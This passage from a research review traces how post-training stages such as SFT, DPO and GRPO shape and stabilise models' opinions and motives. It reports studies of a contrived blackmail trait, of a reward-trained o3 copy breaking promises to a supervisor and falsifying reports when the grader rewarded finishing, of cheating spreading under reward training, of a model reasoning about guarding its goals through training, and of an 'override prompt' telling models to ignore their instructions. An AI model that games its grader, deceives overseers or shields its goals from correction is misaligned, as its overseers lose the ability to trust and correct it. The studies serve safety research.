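−log σ(β [log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x))])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. This makes the chosen answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the frozen copy. If the two answers differ only in politeness, DPO mostly teaches politeness.

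In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and a program gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, those two each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

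### When a model acquires its stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four Llama and Qwen models throughout post-training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from an existing collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. They collected five answers to each question at regular points in training, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They then measured how far the average probability of each stance moved during a post-training step, and what fraction of the step had passed before that average came close to its highest or lowest point.

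SFT changed stances early. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, so nobody had planned these opinions.

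The researchers then trained the models on two popular preference datasets using DPO, SimPO (a DPO variant without the frozen copy) and PPO (an older reinforcement learning method that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point). Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this step caused little or no drift. That is true of abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 on one of the datasets. But on climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both larger shifts than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

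The changes are probably small because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style. To test this, the researchers generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as chosen, DPO raised a small Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they marked the opposing answers as chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward that stance. So a later step can change opinions if its chosen answers take a different stance, but the earlier step still limits how far they move.

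Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first in every run, so it is unclear whether it set the stances because it came first or because it is a stronger method.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) also trace many of the safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini to SFT. But deleting the examples that display a bad trait often fails to remove it. For two traits, one of them a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts didn't. A developer planning a clean first stage would therefore have to consider which model wrote the training examples as well as their content.

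### Swapping the last two steps

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions more tightly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For the two parties, they reworded 100 questions 25 times each, which gave 2,500 training examples. They made eleven versions of this set, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

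They trained three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. In the main experiment, every step before the last used an even mixture of the two groups' answers, and only the last step used one of the eleven mixtures.

The agreement score for Democrats is

agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

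If a model gives the Democratic majority's answer to 84 questions, the Republican majority's to 14 and some other answer to 2, the score leaves out the last 2 and is 84/98, or 0.86. If 70% of the model's last training set was Democratic, it has amplified the imbalance by 16 points. The table gives the average amplification over the eight uneven mixtures that contain both groups' answers. The largest possible average is 25 points.

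| Groups | Model | DPO, then GRPO | GRPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Llama | 0.2 | 17.3 |
| Party | Qwen | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Party | OLMo | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Education | Llama | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Education | Qwen | 2.2 | −5.7 |
| Education | OLMo | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Religion | Llama | 4.3 | 17.6 |
| Religion | Qwen | 8.4 | 14.3 |
| Religion | OLMo | 6.2 | 15.4 |

Finishing with DPO amplified the imbalance more in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Qwen on education, where its answers were more balanced than its training data. The researchers repeated the party runs with three seeds. Most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance, but OLMo's gap on party could be.

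Swapping the steps changed which method used the uneven data as well as the order. DPO amplified more than GRPO in all nine cases even when each came straight after SFT, so part of the gap in the table probably comes from the method rather than the order. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers would have to use the same uneven mixture in both steps.

Some evidence suggests that the order of steps has a real effect. In Llama and OLMo, adding a balanced DPO step between SFT and GRPO reduced amplification in all six cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its eight sampled answers are nearly always the same, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. But in Qwen, the extra step increased amplification in all three cases.

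The models also amplified much less when they reasoned before answering. On survey questions that training hadn't covered, their leanings moved in the direction of the training data but not as far.

### Reversing a leaning

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models different party leanings and then tried to bring them back to an even 0.5. Another round of SFT always worked, and the score crossed 0.5 when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever the starting point. This suggests that in *Value Drifts*, too, SFT had the largest effect because of the method rather than because it came first. The learning rate may explain much of its strength, since Liu and colleagues used a rate 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO or GRPO.

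DPO on an even mixture left models close to where they started. GRPO sometimes couldn't reverse a leaning. A Llama model trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after GRPO with each of the eleven mixtures, including one that rewarded only Democratic answers. GRPO can't reward a model for Democratic answers if the model never gives any.

When both DPO and GRPO followed SFT, their order changed how many of eleven starting models could never reach an even score, but not in a consistent direction. With DPO first, the number was 4 for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 8 for OLMo. With GRPO first, it was 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen and 0 for OLMo.

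### Same answers, different stability

Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily those answers change. To measure this, Liu and colleagues took 297 versions of Llama, classified each by its leaning after the first step and after the last, and tried to push it towards the other party. The flip rate is the share of answers that switch. A model that gives the Democratic answer to 80 questions and then switches to the Republican answer on 20 of them has a flip rate of 25%.

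The table covers three of the interventions on two-step paths. The override prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions and give the number of the other party's answer. Halving the last update undoes half of the last step's change to the weights. Further training uses 40 examples of the other party's answers to different questions.

| Leaning after first step | Leaning after last step | Models | Override prompt | Last update halved | Further training |
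|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 20 | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 15 | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | Democratic | 8 | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Republican | Republican | 23 | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Neutral | Republican | 15 | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Democratic | Republican | 9 | 6% | 48% | 35% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 3 | 58% | 7% | 27% |
| Republican | Neutral | 2 | 7% | 1% | 28% |
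| Democratic | Neutral | 4 | 5% | 21% | 39% |

The models in the first three rows all ended up leaning Democratic. Under the override prompt, those that began Democratic switched 14% of their answers and those that began neutral switched 39%. When the researchers halved the last update, the models that began Republican switched 59% of their answers, compared with 1% for those that began Democratic.

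Suppose, as a simplified example, that on one question the first step gives model A log-odds of −2 for the Democratic answer and the last step adds 3. Model B is at 0.5 after the first step, and the last step adds 0.5. Both end at 1 and give the Democratic answer. If the last update were halved, A would end at −0.5 and switch answers, while B would end at 0.75 and keep the same answer. The agreement score can't distinguish A from B because it records only the most likely answer.

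This also means that the 59% is unsurprising, since undoing part of a reversal will often restore the earlier answer. The rate also depended heavily on the method, at 94% for the three models that DPO had reversed and 38% for the five that SFT had reversed. Further training is a more realistic test, and it showed only a small gap between models that began Republican (37%) and those that began Democratic (26%). The gap was much larger on three-step paths (83% against 28%). This resembles Huang and colleagues' finding that models quickly relearn a behaviour that later training has reversed.

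In the override results, the most stable Democratic-leaning models were those that had begun Republican, which switched only 2% of their answers. This doesn't fit the idea that an early value protects a matching later one. A clear leaning at the start, in either direction, seems to make later opinions more stable. Training on one party's answers, unlike training on an even mixture, gives the model a fixed response to each question, so it may learn to ignore the rest of the prompt. But models that went from neutral to Republican switched only 10% of their answers, less than those that leaned Democratic throughout.

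The last method also mattered for models that went from neutral to Democratic. The override prompt switched 19% of their answers if the last step was SFT and 59% if it was DPO. So a vague first step made the final opinions much less unstable when the second step was strong enough to replace what the first had taught.

Each of the last three rows is based on only two to four models. Even in the larger groups, the models are less independent than they look, because all models with the same starting stance (neutral, Republican or Democratic) descend from a single first-step run. The pattern does hold in the other two families. Across all paths, models that began neutral switched 33% to 38% of their answers under the override prompt, and the rest switched 5% to 17%.

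Training always presented the numbered options in the same order. When the researchers reversed the order, the models' leanings mostly reversed as well. The models had apparently learned which number to give more than which opinion to express, so some of the stability in the table may come from a habit of answering "2".

### Early motives under long reward training

The important question for a staged curriculum is whether early values last through reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. The way GRPO works gives some reason to hope they do. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a model's starting tendencies matter because training can only reward what the model already does. A model that never tries cheating can't be rewarded for it, just as the all-Republican model was never rewarded for a Democratic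 answer.

Even a rare behaviour can spread during training if it earns more reward. Suppose that cheating earns slightly more reward than honest work, and that its log-odds rise by 0.05 with each batch. A model that starts by cheating 10% of the time reaches 50% after about 44 batches, while one that starts at 1% takes about 92. Starting with less cheating delays the change but doesn't prevent it, unless cheating is so rare that the model never tries it or developers stop training in time.

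The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this kind, borrowed from population genetics. Its inputs are how common a behaviour is after SFT and how much better it scores than the alternatives. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well (a correlation of 0.79). The same approach predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. These predictions are useful, but making them requires knowing the reward as well as the model's early values.

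*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training can also make a trait more common without rewarding it directly, if the trait tends to accompany good answers. Traits that tend to accompany bad answers become less common. If blunt answers happened to be more accurate, for example, training for accuracy would make a model blunter.

Trying to please the grader, the program that assigns the reward, can earn reward in almost any training task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reward training makes reward-seeking more likely, and in its toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. This weakens the hope that good early training could solve the problem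 just by making such motives rare.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in a real training run. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. To study honesty, they trained two versions of the earliest copy and two of the latest. They trained one version in each pair on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders want honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how models behave, so a model couldn't just imitate behavior described in them. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it.

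| Point in training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Someone who tested only the version with 9% would have thought it trustworthy. A test on falsifying reports gave a similar result. The researchers also tested all four copies on neutral matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late copy followed the grader's preference more than the early one did, while behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. On two of the four main tests, though, the evidence for an increase was mixed.

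The run shows that reward training can strengthen an unintended motive. It doesn't show that the motive would have displaced well-taught values, because developers hadn't tried to teach any beforehand. OpenAI's test of documents about good conduct addresses that question more directly, and the documents made little difference after reasoning training.

The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after its reward training and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, so the two results may be compatible.

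Developers can also reward the values they want. The later reward would then support values taught early instead of working against them. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated OpenAI's experiment on rewarding good conduct and found broad improvements in one open model but much weaker ones in others.

A capable model might protect its own values. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe a model that occasionally reasons, without prompting, that a bad action during training could make similar actions more likely afterward. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared, but the same reasoning could also preserve a bad goal.

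### Opinions added after pretraining

None of these experiments began with values from pretraining. Liu and colleagues couldn't measure the opinions of their base models, which chose the first option on about 95% or more of the questions, regardless of its content. A model that "began Republican" had therefore just finished a short round of training on Republican answers. Bhatia and colleagues left the effects of pretraining for later work.

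Liu and colleagues used the same survey questions at every step and changed only the method and the mixture of answers, so the steps didn't build on each other. A norm learned through lessons that do build on each other might be much harder to reverse than an answer to a survey question, but we can't tell from these experiments.
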